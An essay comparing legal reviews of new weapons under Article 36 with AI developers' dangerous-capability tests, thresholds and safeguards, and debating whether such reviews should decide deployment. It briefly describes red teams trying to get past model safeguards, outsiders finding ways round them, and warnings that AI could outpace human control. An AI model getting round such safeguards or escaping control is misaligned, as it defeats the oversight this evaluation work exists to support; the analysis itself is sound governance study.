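# What compliance reviews before deployment can and cannot decide about AI systems

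## Weapons reviews and AI capability tests in outline

A compliance review checks a system against criteria fixed in advance and ends in a finding such as pass, fail or pass with conditions. States review new weapons this way to establish whether their forces could use them lawfully. The companies that build the most powerful AI models run a comparable check before release, testing whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. In both cases the finding comes before a larger decision about whether to put the system into use, and people can easily mistake the finding for that decision.

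Weapons reviews offer a longer record than AI capability tests of what a review before deployment can and cannot decide. The treaty rule requiring weapons reviews dates from 1977, while an AI developer first published a policy tying tests to safeguards in 2023.

### Article 36 and its terms

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, restricts which weapons armed forces may use and how they may use them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the Protocol to conduct a weapons review when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare. In the review, the state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that applies to it, would prohibit the use of that weapon, means or method in some or all circumstances. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868,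 in which states renounced small explosive projectiles, contained a forerunner of this duty.

McClelland (2003), who reviewed land equipment for the British Army, explains in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* that bans on particular weapons would have had little effect without some way to track what states were developing. McClelland describes Article 36 as solving this problem by having each state monitor its own weapons.

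The article binds only states that have joined the Protocol. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, puts their number at more than 170, though only a few are publicly known to carry out reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined, but both review weapons as a matter of national policy. The US government has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

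Some lawyers find a second source for the duty in Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect humanitarian law and to ensure respect for it. They argue that a state does not take care to respect the law if it fields a weapon without checking whether it can use it lawfully. Buchan accepts this argument, as do Goussac and Liivoja (2026) in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. Buchan thinks the resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it requires a check only before fielding and only against humanitarian law. Goussac and Liivoja stress that it is broader in one respect. It is not limited to weapons, means and methods of warfare, so it suits software that fits none of those categories or that changes after fielding.

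The drafters did not define these terms. A weapon is usually understood as an instrument for carrying out attacks. Means of warfare include equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as McClelland's example of a mine-clearance vehicle. Buchan would include Lavender, software that Israel's military has used to mark suspected militants in Gaza as potential targets, because its output informs the choice of targets even though people make the final decision. A method is a way of using weapons, such as sending drones in swarms. "New" means new to the state in question, so a missile that one army has fielded for years is new to another state's army that buys it. Modifying a weapon can also make it new, but Buchan holds that the change must be material. Under this test, defensive software that engineers rework to pursue attackers on their own networks needs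 a new review, but a drone that has only been made lighter does not.

The article applies the duty to review a weapon throughout its study, development, acquisition and adoption. The duty begins when a state studies an idea or pays a company or university to research it, though this first review can be light. Development calls for closer scrutiny. A state that acquires a weapon from a manufacturer or another government must carry out its own review and cannot rely on the seller's opinion. McClelland observes that manufacturers emphasize a weapon's good points in their papers and may even declare it legal. Adoption, when the weapon enters service, requires a last check, which can be short if the earlier ones went well.

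Much of a reviewer's practical work is deciding whether a weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". A few weapons are unlawful in themselves; the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), gives poison as an example. Many others are lawful in some uses and unlawful in others. If a weapon destroys everything within a very wide radius, the ICRC advises the reviewer to attach conditions to the approval, to be included in the rules of engagement, the instructions on when troops may use force. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it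 works. The reviewer considers only the weapon's normal or expected use. The ICRC explains that the state need not foresee every misuse, since "almost any weapon can be misused".

### How a capability test runs

A capability test, short for dangerous-capability evaluation, is used to find out whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. Companies differ in the details, but the order of steps is fairly settled. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sets out much the same sequence as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues.

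An AI capability test begins with a threat model, which describes who might use the system to cause severe harm and how. Testers usually develop it with specialists in the relevant field, most often chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks. They use it to identify which abilities would matter. For instance, a novice who wants to make a biological weapon may have access to the published science but lack the laboratory skill.

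Testers cannot responsibly ask a model to help build a real weapon, so they set a proxy task that requires similar skills but does no harm. Proxies are less realistic, and as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes, results on them do not always predict what happens outside the test. The least demanding design in the Forum's account compares the new model's scores on standard biology questions with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model does not score clearly lower, testers can examine a bottleneck directly, for example by checking whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory procedures. In the most demanding design, novices work through a harmless simulation of the core steps of an attack, with and without the model, and testers measure how much more often they succeed with it.

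A model may do badly on such a task because it lacks the skill, because the testers prompted it poorly, or because its training makes it refuse. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance, so that a low score reflects a lack of skill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, logs changes to its testing policy on a public web page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In an October 2024 entry, it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, but judged the risk of seriously underestimating a model's abilities to be low.

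The developer then compares the score with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Shah and colleagues describe matching each threshold to a measurable score. If the model scores below it, the developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to do severe harm and needs no special protection. Otherwise, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its users, restricting access to people the company has vetted, and securing the model against theft. Red teams, whose job is to attack the system, then try to get past these safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that formally separates the stages, with "maximal capability evaluations" first and a "safeguards evaluation" afterwards.

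The decision to release comes last, and people other than the testers may make it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

OpenAI's Astra model went through most of these steps in 2026. In expert-led testing, it found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them (InfoQ, *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, concluded that the model met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. A model meets that threshold when it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems (Kovacs, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’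 Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, 2026). Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it. The company still planned a broad release, with the full cyber abilities open only to a limited group of testers (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026). The Critical finding led to conditions on release, much as a weapons reviewer might approve a weapon for some uses and not others.

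A developer sets out how these steps fit together in a safety framework, its published policy on testing models, applying safeguards and deciding on release. The first version of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023, specified the safeguards that each level of capability would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company also committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

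A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish an argument from inability, which rests on low scores in capability tests, from an argument that the safeguards on a capable model have held up under attack. For the second kind, they write that red teaming can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

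### Three questions to keep apart

Weapons reviews and capability tests touch on what a system can do, whether it meets a stated criterion, and whether anyone should deploy it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the next.

Testers can measure what a system can do, such as how accurately a shell lands or how many software flaws a model finds, but they cannot tell from these results alone how much harm will follow. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm. The harm that actually occurs also depends, in this framework, on where the model runs, what its user intends and what filters screen its output. The ICRC similarly holds that a weapon's effects result from both its design and how it is used.

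Deciding from the measurements whether the system meets a criterion takes judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A system is acceptable if it should be deployed, all things considered. For weapons, this is decided outside the legal review. McClelland points out that buying a weapon is "not a legal process". Officials consider legal advice along with military requirements and cost. Buchan adds that Article 36 requires no ethical, policy or economic assessment. A system can therefore pass the review even if there are serious objections to its use. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that Lavender and Gospel, a related Israeli system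 that proposes buildings as targets, could in principle satisfy a weapons review. It attributes the problem to how forces use them, at a speed and volume that make it harder to comply with the law.

Developers' policies can leave the same gap. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, stated that the company "may deploy" a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed a threshold and had the required safeguards. This wording removed the company's own bar on release but gave no reason to release the model.

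The review and the judgment about acceptability are less cleanly separated for AI than for weapons. OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model that reaches its High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and somebody has to decide what is sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some frameworks also require a second assessment, of overall risk with the safeguards in place, to determine whether the company can deploy the model responsibly. Because these criteria are so open to interpretation, part of the judgment about acceptability is made during the review.

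### Where the two practices match and where they part

In both fields, reviewers work for the body that wants the system and assess it against existing criteria before it is used. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* describes how defence ministries typically review conventional weapons themselves. The negotiators of Additional Protocol I discussed a central agency to review weapons for states but did not create one. McClelland thinks such an agency could never have worked, because no state would hand over details of its newest weapons. AI developers likewise run capability tests on their own models, and the Forum recommends separating the people who test from the people who build.

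The comparison between weapons reviews and AI capability tests is imperfect because a developer that tests its own model is both maker and reviewer. An army that buys a missile has a customer's reasons to doubt the manufacturer, and McClelland expects it to test the manufacturer's claims out of commercial prudence alone.

The two practices also differ in who sets the criteria. A weapons review applies law that binds the state and that no government can rewrite by itself. Even the United States, which reviews weapons by choice, reviews them against rules it has to obey. A capability test mostly applies a policy that the developer wrote and can change, including by lowering its standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July, is the ninth version since September 2023, and the previous version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Constantin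 (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August 2026, after Astra neared the Critical threshold. There can be good reasons for such changes. Anthropic explained that its new threshold would follow the threat more closely, and a policy from 2023 could hardly have anticipated the models of 2026.

Law has begun to narrow this difference. GovAI traces legislation in California, New York and the European Union partly to the companies' voluntary frameworks. OpenAI (2026) has since published a document that matches its practices to the Californian and European requirements. It keeps its own framework as the foundation and says some of its practices go beyond what the law requires.

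The systems under review also differ in purpose. A weapon is designed to do harm, so the legal reviewer asks whether that harm would be unlawful in normal use and may leave most misuse aside. A general-purpose model has many uses, and the tester looks for the harmful ones, so much of a capability test concerns misuse.

Conditions on approval therefore work differently. A commander can order troops to keep an armed vehicle off rough ground, and military discipline enforces the order. A company that releases a model to the public has no such authority over its users, so it has to build its conditions into the product through refusals, monitoring and limits on access. These measures can also make the product less useful to honest users. Shah and colleagues note that removing a dangerous ability from a model altogether, if that is possible, might damage too many of the model's beneficial uses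 to be practical.

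## The case for letting a defined review decide

One position is that the review should decide whether a system is deployed. A government or company writes down its criteria before assessing any particular system, then deploys the systems that meet them and holds back the rest, without reopening the underlying argument each time. For weapons, the criteria are the existing rules of international humanitarian law. For AI models, they are the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks and the safeguards attached to them.

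### States that hold existing law sufficient

When applied to weapons, this position comes up most often in debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Governments discuss them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. In November 2026 most of those parties wanted to negotiate new binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, arguing that existing humanitarian law is enough, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

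The fullest recent statement of the argument is a US working paper of November 4, which Edwards (2026) quotes in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The United States argued that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. It said nobody has shown that autonomous weapons inherently strike indiscriminately or cause excessive injury, or that the law needs new bans to deal with them. It added that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can help forces comply with the law and reduce the risk to civilians. If so, a ban on the whole class would also block weapons that are safer for civilians than the ones they replace, whereas a case-by-case review could approve those and reject the others.

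The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons, and in 2024 Israel described existing law as "a sufficient legal framework" for any future use of autonomous ones. But law is sufficient in practice only if somebody applies it to each new weapon before soldiers use it. Israel (2016) made this link when it called legal reviews "the best instrument" a state has for keeping its forces to lawful weapons, although Article 36 does not bind Israel. Its military lawyers may advise as early as when it is deciding whether to start a project.

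*UK Weapon Reviews*, the UK Ministry of Defence's account of British practice in 2016, explains that reviews also assure commanders, soldiers, politicians, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful. Most of these people could not check for themselves. A soldier ordered to fire a new missile has neither the test data nor the legal training to do so, and relies on someone else having settled the question.

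Some states that consider existing law sufficient put less weight on reviews. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It considered human control important but wanted each state to choose what form it takes, and it did not mention legal reviews. In another United Nations transcript from that month, Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, opposed a binding instrument and accepted reviews only as far as each state's own obligations require them. The US delegation wanted states to work out in more detail how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review, and to share information about their practice voluntarily. India also asked for an exchange of national practice. The CCW GGE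 on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft by the talks' group of governmental experts, already encouraged such exchanges within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy.

Other states build on existing law without claiming that it is complete. In 2025 Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United States and five others submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons "on the basis of international humanitarian law" (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). A year later Britain, Germany and France proposed negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warns in *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) that the public debate can give the false impression that the only choice is for or against a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia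 and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the November conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### The if-then idea

AI developers had no body of law to apply, so they made conditional promises: if a model shows a specified ability, they must have a specified safeguard in place before going further. A company can make such a promise without predicting when the ability will appear. Someone who doubts that it ever will can also accept the promise, since it requires little until then.

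The idea took shape in 2023. That year, Toby Shevlane and colleagues published a paper on testing models for extreme risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites it among early work that implicitly treated a model's abilities as a stand-in for the risk it poses. In September 2023, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the responsible scaling policy as a general framework, and Anthropic adopted the first one. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

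The if-then structure is clearest in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. A capability threshold determined when the company had to upgrade its protections, and the required safeguards set the standard those protections had to meet. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed stronger protection against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic reasoned that this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to do damage with such weapons, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

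Anthropic has since replaced that policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also has an if-then gate. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what 2021 tools could provide. OpenAI must then put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model outside the company. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans a release.

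A bad result has different consequences at these gates than in a weapons review. A weapon found unlawful in all circumstances cannot go ahead unless engineers change it, whereas a model that crosses a capability threshold can normally go ahead once the safeguards are ready. Koessler and colleagues describe the same process in other industries, where a company whose estimated risk exceeds the limit adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. An if-then gate mainly requires that safeguards be in place before release.

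### Why fix the criteria first

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for adopting risk thresholds, which are stated limits on how likely or how severe harm may be. Most of these reasons apply to any criterion set in advance. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, however, they want thresholds to inform decisions alongside other considerations, not to decide alone, and they would rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Someone who wants the review to decide can use their reasons but has to defend a stronger conclusion than theirs.

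Motivated reasoning is the most obvious problem that preset criteria address. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and if it sees the risk estimate before deciding how much risk to accept, it has a strong incentive to find the estimate acceptable. If the limit is written down beforehand, the company can't choose one to fit the estimate. It can still skew the estimate in its favor, and Koessler and colleagues concede that a fixed limit makes this more tempting.

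Weapons reviews are better protected on the first count, because a ministry that wants a weapon cannot change the legal rule. The timing of British reviews also helps. Lawyers review equipment when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular item, and again when the item enters service. The ministry says that raising concerns early could prevent it from wasting significant resources. An early objection is probably also easier to accept, because less money and fewer careers depend on the answer.

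Fixed criteria also make it easier to treat similar cases the same way. With a common unit such as expected deaths, a regulator can see whether it is stricter about one danger than another. US rocket-launch rules once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, about the same total. Capability thresholds have no common unit for, say, skill at persuasion and the ability to act autonomously, so a company could accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues admit that consistent risk estimates could bring the same benefit without any limit, so this is a better argument for measuring risks in a common unit than for making deployment depend on a limit.

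For weapons, this consistency applies only within a single country. Britain reviews equipment that another country has already reviewed and put into service, because states have different legal obligations and interpret even shared ones differently. Competent reviews of the same missile by two countries can therefore reach different findings that are each correct for the country concerned.

A written criterion gives an auditor something to check. British reviewing lawyers require the relevant test results, including those from live firing and computer modelling, and list them in footnotes to their advice. The procurement team confirms that the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer signs. Even a decision that an item needs no review is recorded. An auditor with access to the file can check whether the evidence supports the finding, which is much harder to do when a board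 has only an overall impression that a release is worthwhile. But access is difficult because the files contain classified material, and the ministry says national security will always limit openness. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to explain their estimates in safety cases, though regulators might still have to make their own.

People who disagree about values can often agree on a rule. Someone who fears terrorism and someone who fears lawsuits may both accept that a model able to guide a novice in making a biological weapon needs protection against misuse. The Seoul commitments left room for such agreement by letting companies define their thresholds by a model's abilities, estimated risk or other factors. In September 2026, members of the CCW's expert group were far apart on whether to have a treaty, yet they adopted by consensus a text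 affirming that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that compliance requires human judgment and control. But negotiators can also reach agreement by removing whatever they disagree about. At the United Nations meeting a week later, Brazil and Cuba complained that the final text had lost earlier references to the reliability and predictability of these weapons.

The remaining argument is that without a fixed criterion, someone has to weigh everything relevant, and that is usually the party that wants to deploy. That party holds the data, sets the schedule, and can nearly always find another consideration in favour of deploying. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to consider, among other things, whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. They warn that if companies count competitors' expected systems as part of the existing risk, each may behave recklessly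 partly because it expects the others to.

A preset rule can shift the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, so doubt counted against release without the stronger safeguards. Tying an estimate to a decision also makes the estimate harder to ignore. Shifting the burden to the developer seems the best argument for a gate, because even a crude rule that does this may protect people better than a subtle judgment that the developer makes about its own product.

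### The reply that the values are already in the criteria

Critics object that such a gate leaves out values, because whether anyone should deploy a system is a moral and political question that a test of skill or legality cannot settle. The best reply is that people made those value judgments when they wrote the criteria. States negotiated humanitarian law as a compromise between military need and the protection of human beings, and a reviewer who applies it is carrying out their decision. Anthropic made a similar claim for its 2025 standards: "we have weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development."

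OpenAI's framework contains examples of such choices. The company counts a harm as severe if it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks an ability most closely only if, among other conditions, the harm would be new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because the line has already been drawn at thousands of deaths, the tester who later scores a model does not have to decide where to put it.

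Koessler and colleagues describe how a company or regulator could make these choices openly. It would first set a limit on risk, for example that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. It would then work out how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. Value judgments come in mainly when setting the limit. Greater benefits can justify a looser limit, and particular groups can be given a stricter one, as US rules for oil and gas facilities do for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

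In 2024, however, AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind. Koessler and colleagues found that the companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that harm was. The claim that the values had been settled was therefore, at best, partly true of those early frameworks.

The reply succeeds only if the people who wrote the criteria have some standing to decide for everyone affected. States negotiating a treaty have a fair claim to that standing, but a company writing its own policy has a much weaker one. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set limits on risk.

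The criteria must also cover what people object to. The Red Cross holds that humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice. If people object to a machine choosing a human target, the negotiators of 1977 are unlikely to have considered that objection, and applying their rules does not resolve it.

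Timing also matters, because a company can't write a rule that balances harm against benefit until it has some idea of how the two compare. In 2025 Anthropic declined to set a threshold for cyber operations and promised continuing assessments instead. It said stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because similar abilities could be used for defense. A company can add or revise criteria as it learns more, but each revision reopens the question of values. If it revises a threshold when a model is about to cross it, the rule loses most of its protection against motivated reasoning.

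The finding must also remain true of the system in use. Approval of one version of a weapon is weak evidence about a later version that selects targets differently. France and the United States both named the review of modified weapons among the issues the CCW's experts had left unresolved in September 2026.

Finally, a failed review has to stop the deployment. If a reviewer finds that a weapon would break a rule, that rule binds the state regardless of the review. But at OpenAI, senior leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendation, so a call for stronger safeguards delays a release only if they accept it.

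## The case that reviews are necessary but not enough

One view is that a failed review should stop a deployment, but a passed review shouldn't be enough to permit it. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, both international lawyers, took this view of weapons reviews in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). They argued that if lawyers find a system's normal or expected use would be unlawful, this should override any advice in favour of using it. If the lawyers find the use lawful, the decision-maker can still refuse on other grounds, including ethical ones.

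Goussac and Liivoja argued more fully in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (July 2026) that reviews are "essential but insufficient", giving two reasons for each claim. They want states to keep reviewing weapons, but to settle together the questions that no single state's review can resolve.

### Why states should keep reviewing

People who consider reviews necessary but not enough argue partly from the legal duty to conduct them. That duty would apply even if reviews could determine only whether a system is legal. Developers of general AI models have a comparable duty only in some jurisdictions.

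Reviews are also needed to build confidence between states. Military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, so a national review is the main way for a government to show others that its forces can use a system lawfully. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that governments share how reviewers work, at what points in a system's life they step in, and which standards they apply. They do not expect governments to publish their findings or the technical data behind them. Describing the process can only partly reassure other states, because a sound written procedure does not prove that anyone followed it for a particular weapon.

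AI developers could offer more than states do, because they can give the model itself to an outside tester. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in October 2024, lists independent checks on companies' claims among the benefits of such testing.

Goussac and Liivoja also expect reviews to remain necessary if states agree on new limits. Each country would have to check new systems against those limits, and negotiators would have learned from past reviews how existing rules apply to the technology.

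### What AI does to the review

The first argument that reviews are insufficient is that lawyers developed review methods for other kinds of weapons and software. Goussac and Liivoja name four problems with reviewing military AI: its breadth, its constant modification, the difficulty of testing it reliably, and reviewers' dependence on industry.

AI is a set of techniques that armed forces use for targeting, command, intelligence and much else, and this breadth makes it hard to review. Reviewers have mostly applied the rules on weapons and on the conduct of hostilities. But human rights law may also apply when a system is used outside armed conflict, and the law on when states may use force applies when a system informs a decision to strike in self-defence. Goussac and Liivoja therefore want reviewers to set conditions for lawful use instead of simply permitting or prohibiting the system.

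A general AI model has even more uses, and its testers have no body of rules to work through, as a lawyer does, so they must first think of the possible harms. They also cannot safely generalize from one harm to another. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area does not establish how much the model could help an attacker in another.

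A finding made before fielding can't be assumed to stay valid if the system is constantly modified while in use. Suppliers increasingly deliver military AI as a service that they keep updating and retraining. The ICRC (2026) would require a new review if machine learning changed how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets, but this depends on someone noticing the change.

This problem is worse for general models. The AI Security Institute recommends considering new tests after significant updates, such as when a developer connects a model to web search or lets customers train it further. It also recommends considering them after outside developments, because other people may find new ways to draw out a model's abilities or get around its safeguards. A model can therefore become more dangerous even if its developer changes nothing, and reviews that happen only after the developer's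 updates would miss this.

Reviewers need reliable tests because they have to foresee what a system will do in normal or expected use. For a conventional weapon, tests measure things such as accuracy or error rate. AI systems can be opaque, meaning nobody can inspect how they reach a result, and brittle, meaning they perform worse in conditions unlike their training data. An enemy who tampers with that data could make a system misclassify targets in ways that normal tests would not reveal.

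General models share these weaknesses, but an unreliable model can still pose a serious threat. A weapon that picks the wrong target one time in ten is probably unfit for use, but a model that succeeds at a cyberattack one time in ten may be very useful to an attacker, who can keep trying. The tester therefore needs to know the best the model can do, which is hard to measure. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a 2026 finding that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent can use during a test changes its measured ability, and even how fast the most advanced models seem to improve.

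A state that depends on industry for AI systems must still review them, but it often lacks the means to do so. The company that built the system holds much of the test data and expertise. Trade secrets, classification and fear of liability can keep the data from reviewers, who may also lack the technical knowledge to use it.

An AI developer's own testers can get data more easily, but outsiders who want to check their work face the same difficulty. A defence ministry can at least make test data a condition of purchase. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to compel access to models and relies on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, Kelly relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company would give the institute its new models to test.

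Goussac and Liivoja think states can adapt their reviews to all four features. For instance, a ministry with enough staff could repeat a review after each significant update. The four features are therefore good grounds for distrusting many current reviews, but the second reason is needed to show that even a well-run review should not be decisive.

### Applying rules and making them

Goussac and Liivoja call a review a procedural mechanism. A reviewer checks a system against the law as it stands, which helps the state meet its existing obligations but creates no new ones. Because each state conducts its own reviews, they do not bring states closer to a common reading of the law. Much of the debate about military AI is about what the law should be. Governments disagree about how much human involvement it should require and which uses it should forbid.

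The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules that a reviewer could not make. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Under existing law, a civilian bus can become a legitimate target while it carries troops, but the ICRC is concerned that the bus may have returned to civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it.

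The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. A reviewer can take that risk into account. But the ICRC also fears that such weapons will spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Those dangers mostly lie outside the normal or expected use that a reviewer considers, so a state could find its own use lawful and still add to them.

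The ICRC takes much the same position on reviews as Goussac and Liivoja. It calls them critical, but "not a substitute for States agreeing on international limits". Yet because it derives its recommendations from existing humanitarian law, it expects a rigorous review to produce many of the limits it recommends already. This concession complicates the distinction Goussac and Liivoja draw, and the United States could use it to argue that no treaty is necessary.

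The ICRC replies that states disagree about what existing law requires, and that a treaty would commit them to the same interpretation. The ICRC denies that existing law is complete, but this argument holds even if it is.

States have set such limits before. They adopted restrictions on landmines in 1980, soon found them insufficient, and tightened them in 1996. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before the weapons came into wide use. These precedents are evidence that treaties can work, but not that careful national reviews would have failed to reach the same limits.

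### The same position on capability tests

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) value capability tests as evidence of a model's minimum abilities and as a shared reference point for policy debates. But a test that fails to find an ability does not show that the model lacks it. They conclude that tests should not be "the main determinant of policy decisions".

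Like Goussac and Liivoja, Barnett and Thiergart would give more weight to a bad result than to a good one. They think a developer should set conservative limits, halt if a test shows that a model has crossed one, and resume only when it can make a principled case for safety. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report Righetti's opposing argument that a model that scores low on a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that scores high may still be harmless. For example, a model that answers biology questions may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. If Righetti is right, a developer that follows Barnett and Thiergart will sometimes halt unnecessarily. They seem willing to accept this, since they want limits much stricter than reliable tests would require.

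Barnett and Thiergart object to the quality of the measurement, so their objection matches only Goussac and Liivoja's first reason. Perfect tests would remove the objection, but people would still have to decide how much danger to accept. Barnett and Thiergart also admit that they cannot adequately say what should ensure safety instead.

Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was called until February 2025, cited both its limited authority and the state of the science as reasons for not certifying models. It stated that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'", and that it was neither a regulator nor responsible for companies' release decisions (AI Safety Institute, 2024). In October 2024 it also judged the field "too nascent" for independent tests to provide confident assurance that a system is safe.

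The institute does not appear to have changed its position. In late October 2026, its blog still listed that post and contained no announcement of a certification scheme. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's tests as informing policy and helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". In November 2026, the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That warning covers more than testing, but a body about to start certifying models would be unlikely to give it.

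The institute has not ruled out a larger role for defined criteria. In 2024 it wrote that a "gold standard" for deployment decisions would include a comprehensive set of risk and capability thresholds, and that governments should play a significant part in setting them. Since then, the institute has supplied evidence and an elected politician has asked for a broader rule. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to a parliamentary committee from a letter in which the institute warned that companies now use AI to build their next models (Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

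### Judgment inside the legal test

Goussac and Liivoja's argument depends on the inference that because reviews are "procedural", they "cannot resolve normative questions". That inference can be challenged, because calling something a procedure describes how people reach a decision but doesn't limit what they may consider. A trial is also a procedure, yet a judge who rules on whether a driver took reasonable care is partly deciding how people ought to drive. Over many cases, such rulings settle what the law requires.

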